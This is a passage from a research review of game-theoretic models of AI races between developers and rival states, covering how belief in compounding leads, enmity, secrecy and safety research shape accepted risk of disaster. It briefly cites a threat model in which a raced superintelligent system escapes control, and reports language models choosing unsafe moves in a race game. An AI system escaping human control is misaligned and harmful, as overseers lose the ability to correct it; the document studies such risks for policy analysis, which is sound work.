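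This can happen even with no learning at all. If costs stay at 10 forever, firms that ignore past sales each start with an expected value of 21. In another equilibrium, both firms treat past sales as a lead worth competing for. The firm that gets ahead then has a value of 25.4 and the other 22.4, but each starts with only 19.4 because of the price war that decides who leads. The firms' beliefs make it valuable to be ahead without lowering anyone's costs, which makes this result a precise counterpart to Arbel and Tokson's claim that expecting a race can cause one.

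### Learning that reaches rivals

In the two-buyer example, a firm accepts a smaller loss if its rival learns from the same sale. Fudenberg and Tirole (1983), in *Learning-by-Doing and Market Performance*, find that the effect of such spillover depends on whether firms consider how their learning will affect their rivals' later behaviour. A little spillover raises output if firms ignore this, since each gets some cost reductions from its rival's production, but lowers output if they take it into account, because each knows that its own production will strengthen a competitor. Governments that overlook what their deployments teach a rival could therefore hurry more than governments that consider it.

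For memory chips, Irwin and Klenow estimate that a firm learns three times as much from a unit of its own output as from a unit of another firm's. This gives a leading firm limited protection, because other firms together produce far more than any one firm does. Suppose experience is a weighted total in which a firm's own units count three times. A firm with 10 percent of world output then has 1.2 units of experience for every unit produced worldwide, and a firm with 20 percent has 1.4. At a learning rate of 20 percent, the larger firm's costs are about 5 percent lower, compared with 20 percent lower if firms learned only from their own output.

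Learning also spread between firms in different countries as easily as between firms in the same country. This matters for governments because a national lead lasts only if knowledge stays in the country. Chips are physical products whose makers learn partly by adjusting their own machines, so the three-to-one ratio may not apply to AI.

### From compounding to accepted risk

A firm gives up money for an early lead, while a state that deploys AI early may give up safety. Under the rule drawn from the adoption models, it deploys first as long as the chance of failure is below $1-F/L$. To put compounding into this rule, suppose that capability grows at a continuous rate $g$ a year, that payoffs are proportional to capability, and that the follower always trails by $l$ years. Then

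$$\frac{F}{L}=e^{-gl},\qquad \text{accepted risk}=1-e^{-gl}.$$

| Growth rate $g$ | Three-month lag | One-year lag | Two-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 20 percent | 5% | 18% | 33% |
| 50 percent | 12% | 39% | 63% |
| 100 percent | 22% | 63% | 86% |

The accepted risk is the fraction by which the follower's capability falls short of the leader's. If capability doubles during the lag, the time it takes the follower to reach the leader's present level, the accepted risk is 50 percent. The risk depends only on the product of the growth rate and the lag, so the same proportional error in either has the same effect. With growth of 50 percent a year, a government that mistakes a three-month lag for a one-year lag will accept a risk of 39 percent instead of the 12 percent its own reasoning supports.

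In this formula the follower stays at a fixed fraction of the leader's level, so the lead lasts but does not grow proportionally. If the leader also grows faster, the accepted risk can be much higher. Suppose payoffs depend on capability five years from now, the leader grows at 50 percent a year, and the follower starts three months later and grows at 40 percent. The accepted risk is then 45 percent instead of 12 percent.

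A limit to learning lowers the risk that a government accepts. Suppose two states start a year apart, and each one's capability grows at 50 percent a year for four years and then stops. If each state's payoff is its total capability over 20 years, without discounting, the follower gets 94 percent of what the leader gets, and the accepted risk is about 6 percent. If growth continued for all 20 years, the accepted risk would be 39 percent. Rapid growth over the next few years therefore justifies a large risk only if it continues for much of the period in which the benefits arrive, or if an early lead changes who holds power afterwards.

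Like the rule, these figures assume that failure leaves the deployer with nothing and doesn't harm the follower. A company's owners usually can't lose more than they invested, but a state can. If that extra loss equals the whole gain from leading, the accepted risk falls from 39 to 20 percent, given 50 percent growth and a one-year lag.

### What a government has in place of a price

A state's equivalent of a price cut is to test less or to spend more public money on deploying sooner. The older models describe the spending well, since a subsidy is a known loss that may bring a later advantage. Reduced testing may instead cause no loss at all, or a disaster that leaves no later period in which to recover, so the models describe it badly.

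Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov (2017), in *How Efficient is Dynamic Competition?*, find that when firms compete by investing in low prices, they waste little of the value available to society. Much of what a firm gives up by cutting prices goes to its customers. When a government gives up testing, the public gets the system sooner but also bears the added danger, and the lost safety is not transferred to anyone. The finding that firms compete efficiently therefore offers little reassurance about competition between states.

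For states, the closest equivalent to market share is how widely a country uses its AI and how much it learns from that use. In these models, every buyer chooses one of two sellers, so each sale gives experience to one firm and denies it to the other. But two states can deploy AI in their own hospitals, factories and armies at the same time, and both will learn. If the two-buyer example worked this way, each firm would have its own first customer, both firms' costs would fall to 6, and neither would have a reason to sell at a loss. States would still compete to some extent for foreign customers and for scarce inputs such as advanced chips, and a government can also try to deny those chips to its rival directly.

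Market exit has no close equivalent among states either, because a state can raise taxes to keep a losing programme alive. A government that takes risks in the hope that its rival will give up should therefore be less confident than a firm would be. That hope is more reasonable if the lead could bring lasting military control, which would affect the rival roughly as leaving the market affects a firm.

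Unlike firms, states also have no common authority to restrain them. Fudenberg and Tirole show that a government can improve on the market outcome with subsidies funded by taxes, if these shift incentives to produce towards the later, less competitive phase. Courts can also act against predatory firms, though they must distinguish an attempt to destroy a rival from an honest attempt to become more efficient, a problem that *Sacrifice tests for predation in a dynamic pricing model* (2016) addresses. Two governments would have to agree on any such rule themselves, and each would find it hard to tell whether the other was deploying early to improve its own economy or to shut its rival out.

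The memory-chip industry shows how a government can overestimate a growing lead. Many American observers believed that Japanese industrial policy had moved Japan's firms down the learning curve faster, and that winning one generation of chips would give them an advantage in the next. In a 1986 study cited by Irwin and Klenow, Finan and Amundsen argued from a model fitted to market data that the share of usable chips had risen from about 2 percent in both countries in 1978 to 39 percent in Japan and 26 percent in the United States by 1982. Irwin and Klenow used quarterly data on individual firms and found that Japanese firms learned no faster than others. Experience with one generation helped with the next in only two of the seven generations they studied, and then only weakly. A firm could therefore learn quickly within each generation and still start the next with almost no advantage.

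## Races in which developers can give up safety, since 2013

In the patent and learning-curve models, a competitor goes faster by spending more money. Since 2013, researchers have modelled AI races in which developers can also go faster by giving up safety, so the race helps determine how dangerous the winning system is. Most of these models describe companies or research teams, but their central quantity, the loss from coming second, also applies to governments.

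### Capability, safety and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that much of this work builds on. Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c-s$ builds the first AI, which works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with 0. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets $1-e$, where $e$ is the teams' "enmity". When $e$ is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when $e$ is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

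Enmity, which does not require hatred, is the fraction of the prize that a team loses by coming second, or $1-F/L$ in the terms of the adoption models. Compounding returns therefore raise enmity.

Suppose two states have capabilities of 1.4 and 1.1, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety of 0.8, the follower could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.5. The follower's expected payoff would then be almost 0.5, compared with 0.4 if it let the leader win. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.6, where the follower gains nothing by overtaking because its expected payoff is 0.3 either way. The leader still wins, but with a 40 percent risk of disaster. If enmity were 1, the risk would be 70 percent. In general, the leader's safety is the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

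Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall risk of disaster. These figures are for $\mu=2$. A larger $\mu$ would make capability matter more relative to cutting safety.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
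| Five teams, 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 know nothing about capabilities. If one cuts its safety by a percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a point. But it also bears an extra point of risk in the half of cases it would have won anyway, so the cut gains it nothing and both teams stay fully safe. Once capabilities are public, a leader with a rival close behind gives up safety. A leader that is far ahead stays fully safe, but it was fully safe without the information too, so this case doesn't offset the added risk when the race is close.

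A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if that capability is low. It can win only against even weaker rivals, so it seldom bears the consequences of its lower safety.

The order of the last two columns can reverse. With two teams, an enmity of 0.2 and a $\mu$ of 0.5, the risk is 72 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 35 percent if it also knows the other's. Extra teams can also lower the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. At an enmity of 0.5 and a $\mu$ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent.

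For governments that know each other's capabilities, the model can be used to calculate the risk of disaster from their beliefs about compounding. If two states both expect growth of 50 percent a year and think that the loser will stay one year behind, their enmity is 0.39, which produces an 18 percent risk of disaster at $\mu=2$. If they think the loser will stay two years behind, the risk is 28 percent. In the model, each side chooses its level of safety once and cannot respond to later news, which leaves out much of what governments can do. The warning about information applies only to information about capability, so it is not a reason to hide safety measures from a rival.

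### When regulation helps

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) use evolutionary game theory to study which behaviour spreads if developers copy whoever does best, without requiring anyone to calculate an equilibrium. In the simulations, 100 developers race in pairs. Some always follow safety precautions, some never do, and some start safely and then copy their rival's last move. Unsafe developers avoid the cost of precautions and work 1.5 times as fast, but they may suffer a setback that destroys only their own gains.

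If a large prize is close, speed matters more than anything else. If half the prize, per unit of time, counts as 1, two safe developers get 1 each. Two unsafe developers finish sooner and get 1.5 each if they avoid a setback. An unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize and gets 3 if it avoids a setback, while the safe one gets nothing.

| Risk of setback | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Behaviour that spreads |
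|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | Unsafe |
| 60% | 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | Unsafe |
| 90% | 1 | 0.15 | 0.3 | Safe |

At a risk of 60 percent, developers would all be better off if everyone acted safely, but unsafe behaviour still spreads, so regulation helps. At 90 percent, they come to act safely without regulation. At 20 percent, forcing them to act safely lowers their average payoff. Regulation helps when the risk is between $1-1/s$ and $1-1/(3s)$, where $s$ is the speed advantage. Here $s = 1.5$, so the range is 33 to 78 percent.

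The lower limit depends on whose losses count. Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' average payoff. They find the same limits when a setback also harms the other developers in the race, but they do not count harm to the public. If the public also lost nine times as much as the developer in each setback, unsafe development would be worthwhile only at risks below about 3 percent. A government that cited the 33 percent figure to reject regulation would be ignoring the public's losses.

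When the prize is distant, the gains made along the way matter more than the prize, and safe developers tend to spread, even in some cases where taking more risk would raise average payoffs. So a government that expects decisive AI within a few years should worry more about unsafe racing than one that expects it in decades, even if both think the technology equally dangerous. The copying process fits states less well because it requires many races to learn from, and there are few AI powers and perhaps only one race.

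### Pledges and shared winnings

A regulator may not know whether a risk is above or below the lower limit. To address this, Han and three co-authors proposed voluntary safety commitments in 2022. Developers choose whether to sign a binding pledge to act safely, and only signatories that break it are punished. Developers with good reason to move fast can decline to sign, so a mistaken estimate of the risk does less damage than it would under a rule for everyone. Such pledges would be hard to enforce between states, because the other signatories would have to impose the punishment.

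A pledge can also reduce what developers gain by winning the race. Under a windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI developers promise to give away a large part of any extremely large profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

If the two states from the earlier example, with capabilities of 1.4 and 1.1, both promise half of any winnings to causes that they value at 80 percent of what they would keep, winning is worth 0.9 and losing 0.65. They then compete over a difference of 0.25 instead of 0.5, which is small enough for the leader to choose full safety. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.9, and the follower's rises from 0.3 to 0.65. In this case the leader gains from giving half its winnings away, because it would otherwise have a 40 percent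 chance of ending up with nothing.

Bova and colleagues find that developers usually have more reason to sign an agreement to share the prize when the race is more dangerous. A leader so far ahead that it is already fully safe gains nothing by signing. The agreement also depends on the winner keeping its promise, and a company with enormous winnings might be able to disrupt the legal proceedings against it. A winning state would be even harder to hold to its promise. The model also assumes that the winner can divide the prize. States can share revenue or access to a system, but a government that wants military superiority can't share that superiority without losing it. Later models address the further questions that sharing prizes and liability raises when a disaster hits both sides.

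### Speed, safety and the number of racers

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their budgets between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of being first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would harm every firm. In the model, if the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms together spend more on speed, and AGI arrives sooner and less safely.

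In the model, firms expect to gain from the arrival of AGI if there are few of them, but above a critical number they expect to lose and race anyway. In an invented example, four equal firms compete for a prize of 100, which is lost if there is a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe is 40 percent, and it would cost each firm 100. Each firm expects 15 from the prize and −40 from the catastrophe, for a total of −25. If one firm quit and the risk fell to 30 percent, that firm would expect −30, so it stays. All four would prefer that nobody built AGI. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, suggests that this may explain why some AI company leaders call for regulation while investing billions in the race.

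Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI closer, but their effect on danger changes at the same critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because each firm can increase both safety and speed. If this holds for two rival states, cutting off one state's chip supply would slow its development but might also make its system more dangerous, which matters if a failure there would harm both states.

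Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that consolidation, credible commitments and a cautious public project can each improve outcomes in some conditions. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that convincingly commits to moving slowly leads its competitors to slow down too. A government could reduce the number of domestic racers by merging laboratories, but the foreign rival would remain. If the merger also turned a commercial contest into one over national security, greater enmity could cancel the benefit of fewer racers.

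Economists disagree about whether more competitors mean more danger. In an earlier model, Polborn (2025) found that two players are enough to create the danger and that adding more makes everyone less reckless. The most reckless player in that model alone determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium, which is worrying for a cautious government facing a bold one. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that competition can lead firms to deploy too early, because of a first-mover advantage, or too late, because they wait to learn from a rival's experience.

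### How people play

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 340 paid online participants played a version of Han's race in pairs. In each round, both players chose simultaneously between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, which also had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players won half that each.

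A winner or tied winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had moved unsafely, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment.

In a nine-round race, two players who are always safe expect 59 units each. A player who is always unsafe against a safe rival expects 109 units if the maximum risk is 10 percent, 49 if it is 60 percent and 12 if it is 90 percent. Against a rival who is always unsafe, a player expects 5 units from staying safe and 7 from being unsafe too, even at the highest risk. Two safe players at the highest risk therefore have good reason to stay safe, but only as long as each trusts the other to do the same.

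Participants moved unsafely 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time at both 60 and 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be safer at 90 percent than at 60, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their play. The data supported neither prediction. The best predictor of an unsafe move was the rival's last move. In the fullest analysis, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just moved unsafely.

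The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players were safe, each step a player was ahead cut the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. These results were also exploratory, since the researchers looked for them after their original predictions had failed.

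Earlier laboratory patent races gave different results. In Kassab and Xie's experiment, players who were behind invested least, and players in Zizzo's 2002 experiment showed no clear response to the gap. The rules may explain the difference. Effort cost money in Kassab and Xie's race, whereas in this experiment an unsafe move brought a higher immediate payoff and only a winner could suffer the setback. A player who was far behind therefore had little to lose by taking risks. If a state deploys a dangerous system, however, an accident harms its citizens whether or not it wins the race, so this experiment probably makes risk-taking look more attractive to followers than it would be for governments.

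The way participants responded to a rival's last move is more likely to apply to governments, because matching an unsafe rival was advantageous at every level of risk. But participants knew for certain what their rival had done after each round, while governments often have to guess how carefully a rival has tested its systems.

### How language models play

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same game, each against itself (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). They compared 60 records of play from each model with the 340 from people. In the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe move 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent.

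For five of the models, Pham and colleagues also report the share of unsafe moves at each maximum risk, based on 20 players per treatment. The last row shows the evolutionary model's prediction at its main setting.

| Players | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
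| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |

Neither people nor these models come close to the predicted collapse in unsafe play at the highest risk. Claude Opus 5 does, playing unsafely almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. On average, GPT-5.4-nano plays unsafely about as often as people, but its moves follow no clear pattern, whereas people respond mainly to their rival.

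In races among three, four and five copies of the same model, GPT-5-nano's unsafe share was 16, 27 and 22 percent, and GPT-5.4-nano's was 84, 87 and 84 percent. These results do little to settle the dispute over the effect of the number of competitors, because adding players also changed the payoffs.

A model can also make a legal move without following the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model outside the group of seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent. The seven models may do better, but their moves alone aren't enough to tell.

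Human participants' attitude to risk, measured before the race, had almost no relation to their play. But telling a model that it represented a very risk-seeking executive instead of a very cautious one raised its unsafe share by 50 to 98 percentage points. A ministry using such a model to predict a rival government's behaviour would therefore have to describe that government's appetite for risk in the instructions, and the prediction would largely reflect that description.

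## Races between rival states, since 2021

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, developers choose only once how careful to be, and then one of them wins, whereas a government can usually wait, watch its rival and decide again. Since 2021, researchers have modelled races in which states can wait or pause. The results depend heavily on how much a state thinks it would lose by coming second.

### Waiting to learn

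*Safety Not Guaranteed*, which Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe released in 2022 as a preliminary working paper, models two states competing for a decisive military or political advantage. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge about a technology, and in each period it has a fixed chance of moving up a level. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version gives it a better chance of winning but a higher risk of a disaster that would hurt both states. A state at the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely.

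The winner gets 0 and the loser gets $-e$, where $e$ is enmity, a number between 0 and 1. A disaster leaves both with −1, so each state would rather lose than suffer one. A belief in compounding raises enmity, as in the developers' model.

A simplified version of the follower's choice shows how much risk it accepts. Suppose the follower will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it wins with probability $w$, causes a disaster with probability $d$ and otherwise loses anyway. Waiting is worth $-e$ and deploying is worth $-d-(1-w-d)e$, so the follower deploys as long as

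$$d < \frac{we}{1-e}.$$

If capability grows by 50 percent a year, a state that expects the loser to stay one year behind has an enmity of 0.39, and one that expects two years has an enmity of 0.63. The follower then accepts these risks of disaster:

| Follower's chance of winning if it deploys | Loser stays one year behind | Loser stays two years behind |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 9% |
| 30% | 19% | 52% |

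A trailing state is dangerous when its technology might work. If its technology is poor, it takes little risk even if it dreads losing, because deploying would hardly improve its chances.

The full model gives a similar result. If enmity is moderate or the follower's technology is weak, the follower waits until it has caught up, so the race is safer while there is a gap. If enmity is high and the follower is capable, it deploys at once. A close race can then be safer than a lopsided one, because a follower that has caught up can be more careful and achieve the same performance with a version it understands better. The leader may also deploy early to end the race before a reckless follower causes a disaster.

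Experiments with people support this only weakly. In the race run by Fernández Domingos and Han, winners tended to have made unsafe moves more often than losers. This was probably partly because unsafe moves were faster, but it means that the players who ended up behind were not the only reckless ones.

The model also implies that other countries could sometimes reduce the danger by helping a reckless follower catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the follower gives up. Stafford and colleagues caution against treating this as general advice and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes that the follower give up one dangerous technology in exchange for other discoveries from the leader.

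### When safety research makes a race more dangerous

People sometimes take more risks when an activity becomes safer, which is known as risk compensation. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the added risk can outweigh the benefit of making a technology safer.

In one of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3 and the leader is one level ahead of the follower. The weaker version of the technology carries a 5 percent risk of disaster each time a state deploys it. If the most powerful version carries a 21 percent risk, neither state deploys anything while the gap lasts. The leader may then master the technology and win safely. If the follower catches up first, both deploy the weaker version. With the paper's other settings, the race ends in disaster about 4 percent of the time.

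If safety research lowers the risk of the most powerful version from 21 to 16 percent, both states immediately deploy the most powerful version they have, and the chance that the race ends in disaster rises to about 17 percent. Even lowering the risk to 5 percent would leave that chance slightly above 5 percent, still higher than before the research.

When rival states are more hostile to each other, they deploy the most powerful version at higher levels of risk, so making it safer is more likely to reduce the overall danger. A government that expects strong compounding is closer to this position, so safety research helps it more reliably, but the race is also more dangerous to begin with. Stafford and colleagues find that risk compensation can also occur when a disaster harms only the state that deployed, and when more than two states are racing.

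They suggest that researchers might sometimes delay sharing small safety advances, or work on making less powerful versions of the technology safer so that states use those instead. This advice depends on governments holding back because they know how dangerous the technology is. If a government underestimates the danger and would deploy anyway, withholding a safety advance only makes that deployment more dangerous.

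### What states know about each other

States in that model always know each other's level of knowledge. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, examines what happens when they don't. It keeps the trade-off from Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a state's performance $k$ is its capability minus its safety level, but lets luck affect who wins. The chance that state 1 beats state 2 is

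$$\frac{\exp(mk_1)}{\exp(mk_1)+\exp(mk_2)},$$

where $m$ is the decisiveness of the race. A performance lead of 0.2 gives a 69 percent chance of winning if $m$ is 4, and an 83 percent chance if $m$ is 8.

If two states know that they are equally capable, each chooses a safety level of $2/(me)$ in equilibrium, up to a maximum of 1. At that level, a small further cut in safety would add as much danger as it gained in the chance of winning. The resulting risk of disaster is:

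| Enmity | Decisiveness of 4 | Decisiveness of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 38% | 69% |

A belief in compounding returns can increase both enmity and the perceived decisiveness of the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that states expecting rapid progress probably also believe the race is decisive. A self-reinforcing lead would also make the race more decisive, because a small advantage today would make victory much more likely. A modest change in a government's beliefs can therefore make it much less careful.

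Armstrong and colleagues found that a race between developers who are bitter rivals is often more dangerous when they know each other's capabilities. In their model the best performer always wins, so decisiveness, the degree to which performance rather than luck determines the winner, is infinite. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the result reverses when luck matters enough. In their example, with enmity at 0.9, secrecy becomes more dangerous than public knowledge once decisiveness falls below about 6. At a decisiveness of 6, a developer with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 77 percent of the time.

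This happens because states cut safety for different reasons when capabilities are public than when they are secret. When capabilities are public, evenly matched rivals cut safety to get ahead of each other, but they quickly stop if luck makes the cuts less effective. When capabilities are secret, a weak state cuts safety because it assumes its rival is stronger, and it responds less to a change in decisiveness. Openness about capabilities is therefore most useful early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and most dangerous near the end of a close race. A government that wrongly thinks AI is near a decisive breakthrough could make the race more dangerous by keeping its capabilities secret.

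The race is also more dangerous if both sides run risky tests than if only the winner does, because each side's own caution then protects it less. If states don't know their capabilities, enmity is 0.9 and both sides' tests matter equally, each state's safety falls to 55 percent of its level when only the winner's tests matter, provided that level is below the maximum.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to show how secrecy can make a state take more risks when it thinks it is behind. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds by 1959. By 1961 the United States had built 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had four. This is good evidence that a false belief about a rival can speed up a race, but weaker evidence about safety, because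 a state can build more missiles without testing each one less.

### When racing is the only equilibrium

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give two states a choice between a cautious pace and a faster one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI gets $A$ and the other gets $B$. If only one state accelerates, the cautious one still has a chance $x$ of being first, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost $c$ for the added danger. Accelerating is the best choice whatever the rival does if

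$$(0.5-x)(A-B) > c.$$

If a state gains more than it loses, on average, by accelerating while its rival is cautious, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each races although both would be better off if neither did. If it loses more than it gains, mutual caution and mutual racing are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on whether each state trusts the other to be cautious.

Suppose that $A$ is 100, $x$ is 0.3 and $c$ is 10, and that both states expect capability to grow by 50 percent a year. If they think the loser will be one year behind, second place is worth 61. If they think it will be two years behind, second place is worth 37. One state's expected payoffs are then:

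| What the states do | Loser one year behind | Loser two years behind |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 80.5 | 68.5 |
| This state alone accelerates | 78.3 | 71.1 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 62.7 | 45.9 |
| Both accelerate | 70.5 | 58.5 |

With an expected lag of one year, a state that trusts its rival to be cautious gets a payoff of 80.5 by being cautious too and 78.3 by accelerating. With an expected lag of two years, it gets 68.5 by being cautious and 71.1 by accelerating, so accelerating is the better choice even if it trusts its rival. Accelerating becomes the better choice at an expected lag of about 17 months. The danger is the same in both cases, so a change in the expected lag is enough to rule out cooperation.

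Compounding can also matter before AGI arrives. In another version of the game, the states commit to a pace and receive interim returns in every round until one of them succeeds. Let $p$ be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, $r_c$ the return to each state if both are cautious, and $r_a$ the return to a state that accelerates alone. Mutual caution is then an equilibrium if

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\left[(0.5-x)(A-B)-c\right] < r_c-r_a.$$

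If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, states that expect a two-year lag can both be cautious if mutual caution pays each of them about 0.3 more per round than accelerating alone. States that expect a one-year lag will abandon caution if accelerating alone pays over 0.24 more per round than mutual caution. Small interim returns can therefore decide whether states accelerate when AGI seems distant. These returns probably favour acceleration if starting early brings revenue and experience that a state can build on. A government that expects compounding then has a reason to race even if it doubts that the final prize is worth the danger.

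Roussel and colleagues study two states' choice between racing to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at almost all valuable cognitive work) and pausing to make it as safe as possible. Based on expert surveys, they assume that a system built in a race has a 15 percent chance of escaping control. If the system stays under control, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets $1-W$, where $W$ is the winner's advantage, also called enmity. If it escapes, both states get $-C$, where the harm $C$ can exceed 1.

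The table gives the values of $C$ that produce each outcome when the winner takes everything ($W=1$) and luck plays a small part. In the right-hand column, the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states raced or both paused.

| Outcome | Level rivals | Clear leader |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | below 1.6 | below 1.4 |
| Trust decides | 1.6 to 8.9 | never |
| Only the follower races | never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
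| Both pause | above 8.9 | above 3.6 |

The leader may pause alone because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. The follower is unlikely to win unless it races, so it would pause too only if it feared a much greater harm. When rivals are level, for a wide range of harms, each would pause if it expected the other to, but would race if it didn't.

The belief in a lasting lead matters here too. If evenly matched rivals expect 50 percent growth and a one-year lag, each pauses whatever the other does once the harm exceeds 2.9. With a two-year lag, that threshold rises to 5.2. Doubling the model's measure of technological uncertainty, which gives luck a larger role, lowers the table's threshold of 8.9 to 2.2, in line with the finding that less decisive races are usually safer.

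Abraham and colleagues assume that both states bear the full danger as soon as one accelerates, so a state in their game never gains by being cautious alone. In Roussel and colleagues' game, only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, so a state that pauses alone and still wins gains by preventing one. Which assumption fits AI depends on whether a safe system that arrives first could stop a reckless rival from deploying its own. If it couldn't, a leader has much less reason to pause alone.

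Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. They reason that if superintelligence would bring decisive military power, racing to build it raises the risks of war between great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. They conclude that the real problem is trust. In these games, a belief in compounding raises both the expected harm and the winner's expected advantage, and the states can cooperate only if the harm rises enough. The argument shows that a government can't consistently count the larger prize and ignore the larger danger, but not which grows faster.

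States can also sabotage each other rather than race or pause. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the United States and China and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

### Trinity and Mayak

The Trinity test and Soviet plutonium production at Mayak both involved danger, a rival and pressure to move quickly. These cases can help distinguish the effect of fearing a rival from the effects of facing a deadline and expecting compounding returns.

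In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. The United States nevertheless tested the first bomb on 16 July 1945. Stafford et al. and Emery-Xu et al. both attribute the decision partly to fear of a German bomb. That fear explains why the programme began. Albert Einstein, who had urged the US government to act, later said he would have done nothing had he known that Germany would fail. But Germany had surrendered ten weeks before the test, so fear of a German bomb cannot explain the decision to go ahead with it.

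A diplomatic deadline explains the date of the Trinity test better than expected compounding returns do. President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam, where talks opened the day after the test, and he wanted to know whether the bomb worked. The continuing war with Japan was another reason not to delay. Rivalry with the Soviet Union probably made an early success more valuable. But the expected gains were a quicker end to the war and a stronger negotiating position, and neither required a lead that would compound.

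Trinity is also a poor example of a government accepting a high risk of catastrophe. The physicists had three years to study Teller's idea while others built the bomb, so checking it did not slow the project. A 1946 report by three of the project's scientists concluded that the air would lose energy through radiation faster than any reaction could supply it. Some doubt remained at the test, where James Conant, one of the project's leaders, saw the flash and briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the physicist Arthur Compton's view that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Compton thought a shared disaster was worse than defeat, as do the states in *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

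The Soviet Union was the follower when it started its first plutonium reactor in June 1948 at Mayak, in the southern Urals. The United States had already had the bomb for three years. Leaks forced a shutdown early in 1949. Uranium was scarce, so managers had workers pull tens of thousands of irradiated fuel slugs out through the top of the reactor for reuse, which exposed many of the workers to dangerous doses. The programme had already missed its first target date for a bomb, and both the deadline and fear of the United States favoured taking the risk. The Soviet Union closely resembled the capable follower in Stafford and colleagues' model, except that the harm fell on its own people.

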